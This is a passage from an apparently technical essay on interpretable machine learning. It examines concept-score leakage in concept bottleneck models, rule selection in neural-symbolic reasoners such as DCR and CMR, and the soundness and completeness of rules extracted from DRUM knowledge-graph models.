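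| Sequential | Scores from the finished $g$ | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Scores from $g$ while $g$ is still learning | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | – | 17.5% | – |

Joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, and the concepts stay accurate. According to Koh and colleagues, accuracy improves because joint training can refine the concepts in ways that help predict the species. Later work examined what that refinement involves.

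### How a score can carry more than its concept

*Leakage* occurs when concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean. For example, two equally common species might share every concept on the list, including red wings. No classifier that uses only the true yes-or-no concepts can tell them apart with more than 50 percent accuracy. But if $g$ gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.8 for the second, a classifier with a threshold of 0.85 gets every bird right.

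The difference of 0.1 between the two scores determined the species, but nobody could guess from the words "red wing" what that difference stands for. Nothing looks wrong to the user. Both scores round to yes and both birds do have red wings, so this isn't a reasoning shortcut of the kind that turned a 4 into a 5.

Joint training favors this leak. Under the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the second species' score from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the concept loss by $\ln(0.9/0.8)\approx 0.118$ for half of the birds, or 0.059 on average. Telling the two species apart lowers the species loss from $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ to almost nothing. With $\lambda=0.01$, the leak adds about 0.0006 to the weighted concept loss and reduces the species loss by about 0.69.

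### The experiments that exposed it

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, limited the bottleneck to one concept at a time on the knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 and ten clinical concepts are available. A predictor given the true value of one concept had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. A jointly trained model with the same single concept had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The single score contained nearly all the model's information about the grade. Independent and sequential training gave errors similar to those from the true concept, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

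They also drew saliency maps for the bird images, marking the pixels a score is most sensitive to. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both independent and joint training. They warned that saliency maps may be poorly suited to these models, so this was only a hint that the models were not predicting concepts from the body parts they name.

Concept scores can also carry extra information about an image when the two networks are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, so the correct answer to both was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Its accuracy was 69 percent, compared with the 50 percent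 expected if the scores had conveyed only those answers. The scores helped because they reflect how near an image lies to the boundary of each concept, and a 9, for instance, looks more like a 4 than a 0 does.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless concepts also worked. Each concept recorded only which side of a random cut through the space of images an image fell on. With 100 such concepts, yes-or-no values gave 78.3 percent accuracy in telling odd numbers from even ones, and scores gave 92.4 percent, compared with 99 percent from the pixels.

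In the third experiment, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but it was given labels for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third concept and a guess is right half the time, so knowing only the true values of the two labelled concepts allows 75 percent accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 percent because its scores for those two concepts also carried information about the third.

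In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez examined why models leak. In their example, an animal classifier has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The network can score fur slightly above tail for a cat and tail slightly above fur for a dog, and the classifier compares the two scores. They attributed the advantage of such codes to two shortcomings of strict yes-or-no models: the list of concepts may lack something the label depends on, and a network that predicts each concept separately cannot express that fur and scales exclude each other. With a remedy for each shortcoming, yes-or-no models could compete with leaky ones on synthetic and real data.

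### Putting a number on leakage

Most measures compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes out two. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a score $s_i$ has about the label $y$, compared with the true concept $c_i$, as a share of the label's entropy:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{I(y;s_i)-I(y;c_i),\ 0\}}{H(y)}$$

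For the two red-winged species, the true concept has no information about which is which and the score has one bit, all there is, so the leakage is 1. Interconcept leakage does the same for pairs, and asks whether two scores have more information about each other than the two true concepts do:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\frac{\max\{I(s_i;s_j)-I(c_i;c_j),\ 0\}}{\sqrt{H(s_i)\,H(s_j)}}$$

A third score, LEAK, comes from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). It ranks the concepts by how weakly they relate to the label and checks whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true values would. In the paper's example, a model that has to recognize men encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

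*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage from a single training run of each of four models: 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a fourth design, ECBM. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not by itself show that a model's concepts drove its output.

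The bird labels create a second problem because every image of a species has the same true concepts. A network could recognize the species first and then output that species' usual attributes. Its concepts would match the labels exactly and all three measures would be zero, even though the network had derived the explanation from the answer.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give good reason to think something like this happens. They found that crowd workers' notes on individual images agree with the species-wide labels on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. A network that reported only what is visible would therefore score about 82 percent on concepts, but the published models score around 95 percent.

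When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the annotations alone, the best classifier reached 37.5 percent accuracy. The annotations are noisy, and a good network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no mark misses, so this figure is a reference point rather than an upper limit. But it is well below the 70 percent or more usually reported for bird models.

They then trained a simple classifier on each model's displayed scores, and another on the same scores rounded to yes or no, to see how well each could predict the species. They included the concept embedding model, which shows the user one score per concept but passes a vector for each concept to its own classifier.

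| Model and labels | Its own species accuracy | From displayed scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-wide labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Bottleneck, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, species-wide labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Embedding, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-image labels, the embedding model is 15 points more accurate than its displayed scores can account for. A classifier trained on its hidden vectors recovers the difference, so the vectors carry information to the output that the scores don't show. The ordinary bottleneck has hardly any such gap, but this does not explain how its scores come to contain enough information to account for nearly all of its accuracy.

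Much of the answer depends on how much of the image each concept score can use. In a purpose-built model whose scores could each depend on the entire image, the species could be recovered from the scores 72 percent of the time. Limiting each score to the best-matching patch of 33 by 33 pixels reduced this to 43 percent, close to the reference point, and lowered concept accuracy from 95.8 to 90.4 percent. Joint training of the restricted model then raised species accuracy to 55 percent but cut concept accuracy to 70.6 percent, a trade-off the loss calculation predicts. Saralajew and colleagues caution that swapping the network may change more than the patch size.

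Small patches also make it possible to trace each concept to a place in the image. The deciding patch was near the head 80 percent of the time for head concepts, but near the correct part only 18 percent of the time for body concepts, because the network tended to infer other parts from the head, which identifies the species well. Per-image labels raised the body figure to 46 percent, though tails and legs stayed below 10 percent.

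They also blurred the part of the image that a concept refers to, much like the second loan test, where the input changes and the trace does not. In the embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases.

### Correcting a concept as a causal test

Concept bottleneck models became popular because users can correct the concepts they predict. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can set that concept to its true value, and the classifier recomputes the grade. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had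 corrected several groups.

Correcting a concept score is the first of the two loan tests, an edit to a stated step. If accuracy rises, the species prediction depends on that score and changes broadly as the concept's name suggests, so the trace is not purely decorative. In a network that predicts concepts and species in parallel from the same image, the correction would not change the species prediction.

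But correcting a concept replaces its score, so it doesn't test how the network produced that score. If the network inferred "red wing" from the head, setting the value by hand still pushes the classifier towards red-winged species. The rise in accuracy is therefore evidence about the classifier $f$, but not about the concept predictor $g$. Accuracy may rise even if the model hasn't learned to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained a network without a bottleneck, penalizing wrong species but not wrong concepts, and overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. Correcting those neurons later improved its accuracy. Without correction, their values tracked the concepts moderately well, scoring 80.8 where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 93.9 for an independently trained bottleneck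 model.

In the bird data, the "true" value of a concept is the one typical of the species, so each correction also gives the model a hint about the answer. Koh and colleagues make a related point, calling their bird results optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species never differ.

A fall in accuracy after concepts are corrected can also be a sign of leakage. In the red-wing example, correcting both scores to 1 makes the two species look identical, and the classifier, whose threshold is still 0.85, assigns every bird to the first species. Accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent even though every correction was true. In a knee model that gave concepts little weight, Koh and colleagues found that replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Leakage is not necessarily the cause in every such case, since a classifier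 trained on predicted scores may handle exact values badly because they were absent from its training data.

### What the remedies remove and what they cost

The obvious fix is to round the scores, producing *hard* concepts, which *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes as preventing leakage but reducing accuracy. Rounding does erase the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but the table above shows how much information survives. With species-wide labels, rounding lowers the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy by about half a point and leaves 68.5 percent of species recoverable, because 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 200 species. With per-image labels, accuracy falls by 5 points and 52 percent remain recoverable, still well above 37.5. The accuracy loss on this dataset is small largely because rounding removes so little information.

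Autoregressive prediction keeps the concepts hard but predicts each one from the image and the concepts already predicted, so a network that has predicted fur can rule out scales. Havasi and colleagues report that this significantly improved both concept accuracy and accuracy after corrections, compared with soft scores. The main drawback is speed, since the concepts have to be sampled in sequence. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) mentions a later method designed to avoid this slow sampling. Autoregressive prediction does not help distinguish two species with identical concepts, because it adds no new concepts to the list.

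A declared side channel does add it. Havasi and colleagues let the network learn a few unnamed yes-or-no concepts alongside the named ones, which improved the accuracy of hard models without harming concept predictions or corrections. A small extra network can also guess the unnamed concepts from the named ones, so a user can switch the channel off and get an answer that rests on named concepts alone. Comparing the two modes estimates how complete the list is:

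$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

This value is 1 when the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the label, and 0 for our two species. The channel doesn't remove the unexplained information, but it lets a user see how much there is. Keeping the named concepts hard seems to matter here. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a soft model a spare unit for the missing third concept, the unit did not reliably capture it, and the two named scores still leaked information about it.

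Information penalties act directly on the scores. The Minimal CBM in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each internal representation from its concept, so that training can discourage whatever the concept fails to predict. For the red-winged birds, this would pull the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 together and return accuracy to 50 percent. Any penalty that removes the leak also removes the accuracy that came from it. Weaker penalties may do less than they appear to. Mahinpei and colleagues used a method for making concept representations uncorrelated and could still predict each concept from any of the representations, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in other ways.

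These studies used different data and different measures, so their figures can't be used to rank the changes. The small patches used by Saralajew and colleagues removed 29 points of species information, the largest reduction from any of the changes in a direct comparison. They also lowered concept accuracy by 5 points, a loss worth accepting only for someone who needs the concepts to come from the right part of the image.

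### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the search for leak-free models is misguided. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack and a strict model cannot use. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6 percent accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3 percent, predicted the named concepts about as well, and improved when a user corrected them.

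The method adds a penalty for predicting the wrong species when every named concept has its true value. On this account, leakage is then *benign* if the unnamed part holds what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the component that a correction changes. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky and the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two strict models from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

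So the leaky model seems to use the named concepts much as the strict one does. But this is little evidence of how it identifies the birds that only it gets right, and most of the 26-point difference presumably comes from information that has no name. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful and that, with an incomplete list of concepts, a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions either. The second claim seems wrong, or at least confuses the model's prediction with the bird's real species. The strict model's concept scores account for its prediction, even a bad one, but they can't account for the real species. The leaky model is the better choice for identifying birds, though anyone who has to justify a decision by listed criteria may have to accept the less accurate strict model.

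Corrections are also less dependable than the defence suggests, according to Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote. They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The defence already included part of this point, that a model's response to corrections also depends on its classifier. The experiments add a practical problem, since the penalty covers only the case where a user corrects every concept, and people with 50 concepts in front of them will correct only a few.

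Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting every concept helped on average, but 91.2 percent of the orders passed through a point where the average loss was higher than with no correction. Adding a second penalty, on any single correction that raises the loss, reduced this to 51.4 percent while species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. Even without the second penalty, the increase in loss was small, averaging 0.0054 at the worst point of an order, and the second penalty reduced it to 0.0004.

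## Networks that choose which rule to apply

Another way some designers make up for an incomplete list of concepts is to let a network choose, for each input, the rule that combines them. A symbolic engine then executes that rule. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) calls this pattern "neural generation and interpretable execution". The network is a rule selector like the one in the biased bank, and anything it detects in the input can affect the answer through its choice of rule.

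### A rule written for each input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR). It represents each concept both as a truth degree between 0 and 1 and as an embedding, a list of numbers that holds more detail about the input but has no readable meaning. Two small networks build the rule from the embeddings. One determines whether a concept is relevant to the class, and the other whether the rule requires it to be true or false. DCR then applies the rule to the truth degrees alone.

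The table follows their example of recognizing a banana, with slightly less certain truth degrees.

| Concept | Truth degree | Relevant | Value the rule requires | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1.0 | No | – | 1.0 |
| Round | 0.1 | Yes | False | 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.8 | Yes | True | 0.8 |

The engine uses the lowest contribution as the score, so "banana" scores 0.8, and the printed rule is "banana if not round and yellow". An irrelevant concept contributes 1, so it cannot lower the score.

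DCR stores no list of rules and may write different rules for two bananas. To summarise its behaviour, Barbiero and colleagues round the rules it wrote for the training examples to plain yes-or-no logic and join them with "or". On digit addition, this gave sensible results, such as "17 if the digits are 9 and 8, or 8 and 9". DCR's accuracy was 97.4 percent, within one percentage point of the best system that had been given the rules of addition. For the rules Barbiero and colleagues list, rounding changed the label in at most 0.02 percent of cases. They acknowledge that the combined rules may still differ from the model's exact reasoning.

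### A rule picked from a memory

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) address this lack of an overview with the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR). During training, CMR learns a fixed *rulebook* that a person can read before anyone uses the system. Each rule specifies whether each concept must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter.

Suppose the rulebook for "apple" has two rules, "red and not square" and "not red and not square", the second for green apples. The input is a photograph of a red apple on a table. One network predicts the concepts: red, not square, table. The selector, which works from the image, gives the first rule a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The engine evaluates both rules and adds up the results:

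$$P(\text{apple})=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,r_s(c)=0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0=0.8$$

Here $p(s\mid x)$ is the weight of rule $s$ for image $x$, and $r_s(c)$ is 1 if the rule is true of the concepts and 0 otherwise. The system answers "apple" and prints the first rule.

The answer is a weighted vote, so it can occasionally differ from the output of the printed rule, which has the most weight. If three rules have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first outputs yes while the other two output no, the answer is no. This cannot happen if one rule has more than half the weight.

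A more serious problem appears if the selector reverses its weights in the apple example. With 0.2 on the first rule and 0.8 on the second, the answer becomes "not apple", although the concepts are the same and the engine still works correctly.

### Two rules that allow any answer

Reduce the memory to two rules about a single concept $c$, "$y$ if $c$" and "$y$ if not $c$".

| Concept $c$ | Selected rule | Output |
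|---|---|---|
| True | $y$ if $c$ | Yes |
| True | $y$ if not $c$ | No |
| False | $y$ if $c$ | No |
| False | $y$ if not $c$ | Yes |

The selector can produce either output whatever the value of $c$. If it has already worked out the label, it only needs to pick the rule that yields that label. The printed rule is valid, and it passes the first loan test as long as the rule stays fixed. But it doesn't show why the system chose this rule rather than its opposite.

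Debot and colleagues use the same freedom to prove that CMR can match any neural network classifier, whatever its concepts. Their proof uses three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be true, and one that requires every concept to be false. For any input, at least one of the last two fails, so the selector can always produce either answer. They acknowledge that with these rules "the selector simply becomes a proxy for y".

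This also happens in trained systems. In one experiment on photographs of faces, CMR had only one concept, "five o'clock shadow", and had to predict black hair, wavy hair and whether the person was male. For each, it learned a rule that was always true, a rule requiring the shadow and a rule requiring its absence. It could therefore explain someone's wavy hair by the absence of a five o'clock shadow. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful and attribute them to the use of only one concept.

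But more concepts don't necessarily remove the problem. CMR had twelve concepts for restaurant reviews, covering food, service, ambience and noise. Its rulebooks for "positive" and "negative" each contain an always-true rule and at least one that no real review can satisfy, because it requires the food to be good, bad and unknown at once. Ordinary rules also overlap. One rule for "negative" applies when the food is bad, neither the service nor the ambience is good, and there is no information about noise, but every such review also satisfies a rule for "positive". How much this matters depends on how often the selector picks these rules, which the rulebook doesn't show.

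### Later designs

The successors extend the idea but still use a network to choose the rule. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents H-CMR, in which rules also derive some concepts from others, so "danger in front" might follow from "pedestrian present". The selector receives the concepts that the rules can use and an embedding of the input. Correcting a concept can therefore change both which rule the selector picks and what that rule yields. H-CMR needs only two rules per concept to match any neural classifier, as the table above would suggest. The paper accepts that rules may be noisy when the concepts are insufficient, but argues that this doesn't matter because only the selected rule has to give the right answer. This is a good defence of the system's accuracy, but a noisy rule is a poor explanation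 if it is right only when a network selects it.

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logical rules with a small set of formulas, either weighted sums or expressions built from operators that the user picks. The researchers report that having several formulas compensates for missing concepts. If the answer depends on something the concepts leave out, that information has to come from the choice of formula. Two weighted sums that differ only in their constant term are the numerical counterpart of "$y$ if $c$" and "$y$ if not $c$", because the choice between them determines how much is added, and the printed formula shows that amount without showing why it was chosen.

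*CLMN* (2025) presents a related design for text, in which the rules affect the output less directly. It builds DCR-style rules over the concepts in a passage, but warns that a classifier using only those rules would perform badly because it would not make full use of the feature vectors.

### Executing a rule and explaining its choice

In CMR and DCR, the output follows from the selected rule, apart from split votes and rounding. The traces do not give the reasons for selecting that rule, since neither system prints anything about the selection. Barbiero and colleagues write that DCR gives the user "full knowledge and control" over the step from concepts to answer, but this is true only after the rule has been selected.

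A test can separate the two. Hold all the concepts fixed, change the raw input, and record how often the selected rule changes. In practice, a tester would collect pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ with the same predicted concepts $\hat c$ and estimate

$$P\big(s(x)\neq s(x')\mid \hat c(x)=\hat c(x')\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is the rule with the most weight. If the rate is zero on a wide range of inputs, the choice depends only on the concepts, and someone could list which rule goes with which combination. If it is well above zero, something outside the trace influences the choice. The tester should also count how often the label changes. A new rule with the same label means that the system has given a different reason for the same decision, as the biased bank did when it switched to the record rule. If the label changes too, the unstated factor decided the case.

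Nobody seems to have published this test for any of these systems. Barbiero and colleagues ran a related one, in which they added small random changes to the input and measured how much the explanation changed. DCR scored 0.000, meaning no change, on three of four datasets and 0.165 on the fourth, while LIME, a common method for explaining a model from outside, scored between 0.013 and 1.900. But they considered only input changes that left the prediction the same, which excludes the most revealing cases, where the concepts stay the same and a different rule reverses the answer.

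In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) treat CMR's selection as a *side channel*, their name for a bypass, which they consider uninterpretable whatever form it takes. To switch it off, they replace the weights for each input with the average weights over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same after this replacement. Models of this kind depended heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy.

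The score counts labels, not rules, so it would not detect a system that changes its reason but keeps its decision. It can also be misleadingly good. For example, a memory might hold one always-true rule and one never-true rule, with a selector that picks the never-true rule for 90 percent of inputs. With average weights, the system always answers no, which matches its normal output 90 percent of the time, even though the selector decided every case. The paper also understates the sampling error. For a score of 60 percent on 1,000 inputs, it gives a margin of 2 points, but the inequality it cites gives about 4.3.

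### What the accuracy figures imply

Published results show that the rate in the proposed test can't be zero for some tasks. Debot and colleagues trained several systems to add two handwritten digits, once with concepts for all ten digits and once without the concepts for 0 and 1. All the systems used yes-or-no concepts, so information couldn't leak through scores. The last column shows results for faces with 37 concepts, where an answer counts as correct only if all three attributes are right.

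| System | Sums, all digits named | Sums, 0 and 1 unnamed | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with neural classifier | 97.4% | 72.5% | 50.3% |
| Bottleneck with decision tree | 96.7% | 77.6% | 49.6% |
| DCR | 90.7% | 92.2% | 35.7% |
| CMR | 97.3% | 94.7% | 63.2% |

Without names for 0 and 1, the pairs 0+3 and 1+3 have identical concepts. A system given only the true concepts would have to guess whenever a 0 or a 1 appeared, which happens in 36 percent of sums if all digits are equally common. At best it would guess right half the time, for a total accuracy of 82 percent. CMR and DCR both exceed this by a wide margin, so they must have used other information to distinguish the unnamed digits. In CMR, that information came through the selector, which received the network's internal representation of both images.

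The rulebook contains a rule for "the sum is 3" and a rule for "the sum is 4" that both require one digit to be a 3 and no other named digit to be present. Given 1+3, the selector picks this rule for 4 and a failing rule for 3. Given 0+3, it does the reverse. The trace for 1+3 therefore amounts to "the sum is 4 because one of the digits is a 3", with no reference to the 1. This can't be a rare accident, because even if all of CMR's errors fell on additions that include a 0 or a 1, it would still get about 85 percent of those right.

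On faces, CMR's lead of about 13 points over the bottlenecks supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because there is no calculated ceiling. In another experiment on reviews, Debot and colleagues gave CMR the rules from a decision tree and did not let it learn any others. CMR was still more accurate than the tree, which they credit to the selector.

DCR's largest gains, up to 25 percent over other interpretable models, likewise came on tasks where the embeddings contain information that the truth degrees lack. In one, Barbiero and colleagues trained DCR on three facial attributes and tested it on a partly different set of three. It still did well because it built its rules from embeddings, which were similar for correlated attributes. The attributes named in a rule could therefore change even when the rule was based on much the same information.

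### What holds the selector back

CMR uses three measures to keep its rules meaningful. The first is a small memory, with at most 3 rules per bird species, 5 per facial attribute, 15 per review label and 20 per sum. This makes the rulebook readable but doesn't restrict the selector much, since even three rules can allow any answer.

CMR can learn very good rules when its concepts are complete. In every run with all ten digits named, it found the correct rules for addition, and for telling odd from even digits it learned to ignore their colour. With too few rules, it merged different cases into one rule. For example, one rule for "the sum is 3" accepted 1 or 3 as the first digit and 0 or 2 as the second. This rule fits 1+2 and 3+0, but it also fits 1+0 and 3+2, so the selector had to choose a different rule for those two pairs. After the researchers added a separate rule for 1+2 by hand, further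 training narrowed the learned rule to 3+0.

The second measure is a training term that rewards rules for resembling the examples they are used on. For each concept, a rule scores 1 if it requires the value that the example has, 0.5 if it ignores the concept and 0 if it requires the opposite value. These scores are then multiplied. An always-true rule ignores all twelve review concepts, so it scores $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.0002. CMR learned such rules anyway, because training also rewards correct labels and the more typical rules did not cover every review.

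The term does not discourage the pair of rules "$y$ if $c$" and "$y$ if not $c$". When the answer is yes, the first rule matches the example perfectly if $c$ is true, and the second does if $c$ is false. When the answer is no, the term doesn't apply. Debot and colleagues explain that only rules for positive cases can be typical examples, and they leave explaining negative cases to future work. For now, the trace behind a "no" may be a rule that no input could satisfy, which would be of little use to someone whose loan application was rejected.

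The third measure, verification, is the most useful because it doesn't depend on what the selector does. A program treats the selection as unknown and checks whether a property holds whichever rule the network picks. For faces described by twelve concepts, Debot and colleagues proved that CMR never predicts wavy hair for someone it has labelled bald, since every wavy-hair rule either requires "not bald" or can never be true. At the bank, the same method could prove that the system never declines an applicant with a low debt ratio and a record not labelled poor, but it could not show that the network labels records fairly.

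How much anyone can prove about CMR depends on its rulebook. Because the rule for positive reviews is always true, no one can prove that CMR never calls a review positive when the food is bad. Such a failed proof is a useful warning that the rules leave the output up to the selector.

Debot and Marra constrain the selector directly by adding a training penalty for any difference between the normal prediction and the prediction made with average weights. They report that the penalty substantially reduces reliance on the side channel but causes some loss of accuracy when the concepts are incomplete.

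A stricter design shows the selector only the concepts. Debot and colleagues did this for the sums with all ten digits named, and CMR reached 97.3 percent, about as good as the best bottleneck. If the selector receives plain yes-or-no values, the same concepts always lead to the same rule, so the proposed test would give zero by design. For the sums with 0 and 1 unnamed, the same restriction would again limit CMR to 82 percent.

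## Rules extracted from knowledge-graph models

Unlike CMR and DCR, which execute the rules they print, some models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs multiply matrices and execute no rules. After training, a separate procedure converts their weights into readable rules, which researchers offer as an explanation of the predictions. Researchers can sometimes prove whether the rules agree with the model, so these models are the best case for judging how useful a guarantee about a rule set is.

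### From matrices to rules

Knowledge graphs are nearly always incomplete, and a completion model predicts missing facts from those recorded. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced one such model, Neural-LP. It represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every entity. The matrix for "contact" has a 1 in Alice's row and Bob's column if the graph records that Alice has met Bob, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying two matrices corresponds to following two links, one after the other. In the product of "contact" and "diagnose", the entry for Alice and flu is the number of people Alice has met who have a flu diagnosis.

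Nobody tells the model which relations to follow, so at each step it uses a weighted mixture of all of them. For paths of $L$ steps, the scores are the entries of

$$\prod_{j=1}^{L}\ \sum_{k} a_{j,k}\,M_k$$

where $M_k$ is the matrix of relation $k$ and $a_{j,k}$ is its learned weight at step $j$. Multiplying this out gives one term for every sequence of relations, and each sequence can be written as a rule. If "contact" has weight 0.9 at the first step and "diagnose" has 0.8 at the second, the extraction procedure prints "$x$ has disease $y$ if $x$ has met someone with $y$" with a confidence of 0.72. The full Neural-LP model also mixes in results from earlier steps, so that its rules can differ in length.

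A model that scores rules with a single product of relation weights, one for each step, cannot learn two rules without also learning mixtures of them. Suppose a brother's sons are nephews, and so are a nephew's brothers. To learn both rules, the model could give weights of 0.5 to "son" and "brother" at the first step, and to "brother" and "nephew" at the second. Both rules then have a confidence of 0.25, but so do two mixtures of them, under which a nephew's son and a brother's brother also count as nephews. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved in *DRUM* that such mixtures are unavoidable in a single product, and designed DRUM to add up several products, each of which can specialize in one rule.

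DRUM can also follow links backwards, and it has an extra relation that connects each entity to itself, which uses up the spare steps of short rules. It predicts a fact when the score exceeds a threshold $\beta$. The confidence of a rule of full length is

$$\alpha_r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j=1}^{L} a_{i,j,k_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of products and $k_1,\dots,k_L$ are the relations in the rule. The extraction procedure prints every rule whose confidence exceeds a second threshold, $\gamma$.

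The model counts paths through a brother's brother in favour of "nephew", so a good explanation of the model should include that rule even though it is false of families. The worrying rules are those that look sensible but misdescribe the model.

### Soundness and completeness

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, define the agreement between rules and model precisely. For a dataset $D$, which is any finite set of facts, let $T_M(D)$ be the facts that the model predicts and $T_R(D)$ the facts that follow from applying the rules once. The rules are *sound* if

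$$T_R(D)\subseteq T_M(D)\quad\text{for every } D$$

and *complete* if

$$T_M(D)\subseteq T_R(D)\quad\text{for every } D$$

Wang and colleagues call rules with both properties *faithful*. Their definition mentions only inputs and outputs, so it means the rules are equivalent to the model, not that they are causally faithful. The equivalence must hold on every possible dataset, so no test set can establish it, but a single graph on which the rules and the model disagree can refute it.

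In one medical example, Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and the model predicts only flu. A rule that assigns people every disease their symptoms can indicate would be unsound, because it would also predict tuberculosis for Alice, which the model does not. An incomplete rule set might leave the flu prediction unexplained.

### One flu contact or two

A very small DRUM model is enough to show the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues give "contact" a weight of 1 at the first step and "diagnose" a weight of 1 at the second, set all other weights to 0, and set $\beta=1.5$. Alice's score for flu is then the number of flu patients she has met. The extracted rule is

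$$\text{diagnose}(x,y)\leftarrow \text{contact}(x,z)\wedge \text{diagnose}(z,y)$$

with a confidence of 1.

| Flu patients Alice has met | Score | Model predicts flu | Rule derives flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The model requires two contacts to predict flu, but the extracted rule requires only one. Changing the extraction threshold $\gamma$ does not fix this mismatch. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the procedure outputs an unsound rule; otherwise it outputs nothing and leaves every flu prediction unexplained.

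The rule also fails an intervention test. Suppose Alice has met Bob and Carol, who both have flu, and a doctor reads that the model predicts Alice has flu because she met Bob. Deleting Alice's contact with Carol from the graph makes the prediction disappear, even though the stated reason is still true.

A longer rule of the same kind would not solve this. The rules are in Datalog, a simple language in which a conclusion holds whenever the facts in the graph match all the conditions. A rule could require a contact $z_1$ with flu and a contact $z_2$ with flu, but both variables could stand for Bob.

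Wang and colleagues use this to prove that for some DRUM models no Datalog program is faithful. In Alice's case, a faithful program would have to derive flu when she has met Bob and Carol. If Carol's name is then replaced with Bob's in every fact, every rule that applied before still applies, unless the program mentions Carol by name, because Datalog conditions can require facts to be present but cannot require two people to be different. The program therefore still derives flu, although Alice has now met only one patient and the model predicts nothing.

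Soundness alone is easier to guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound whenever $\gamma \geq \beta$. DRUM's weights are never negative, so extra paths never lower a score, and one match is enough for a rule with confidence above $\beta$ to produce the prediction. For some models, any $\gamma$ below $\beta$ gives unsound rules.

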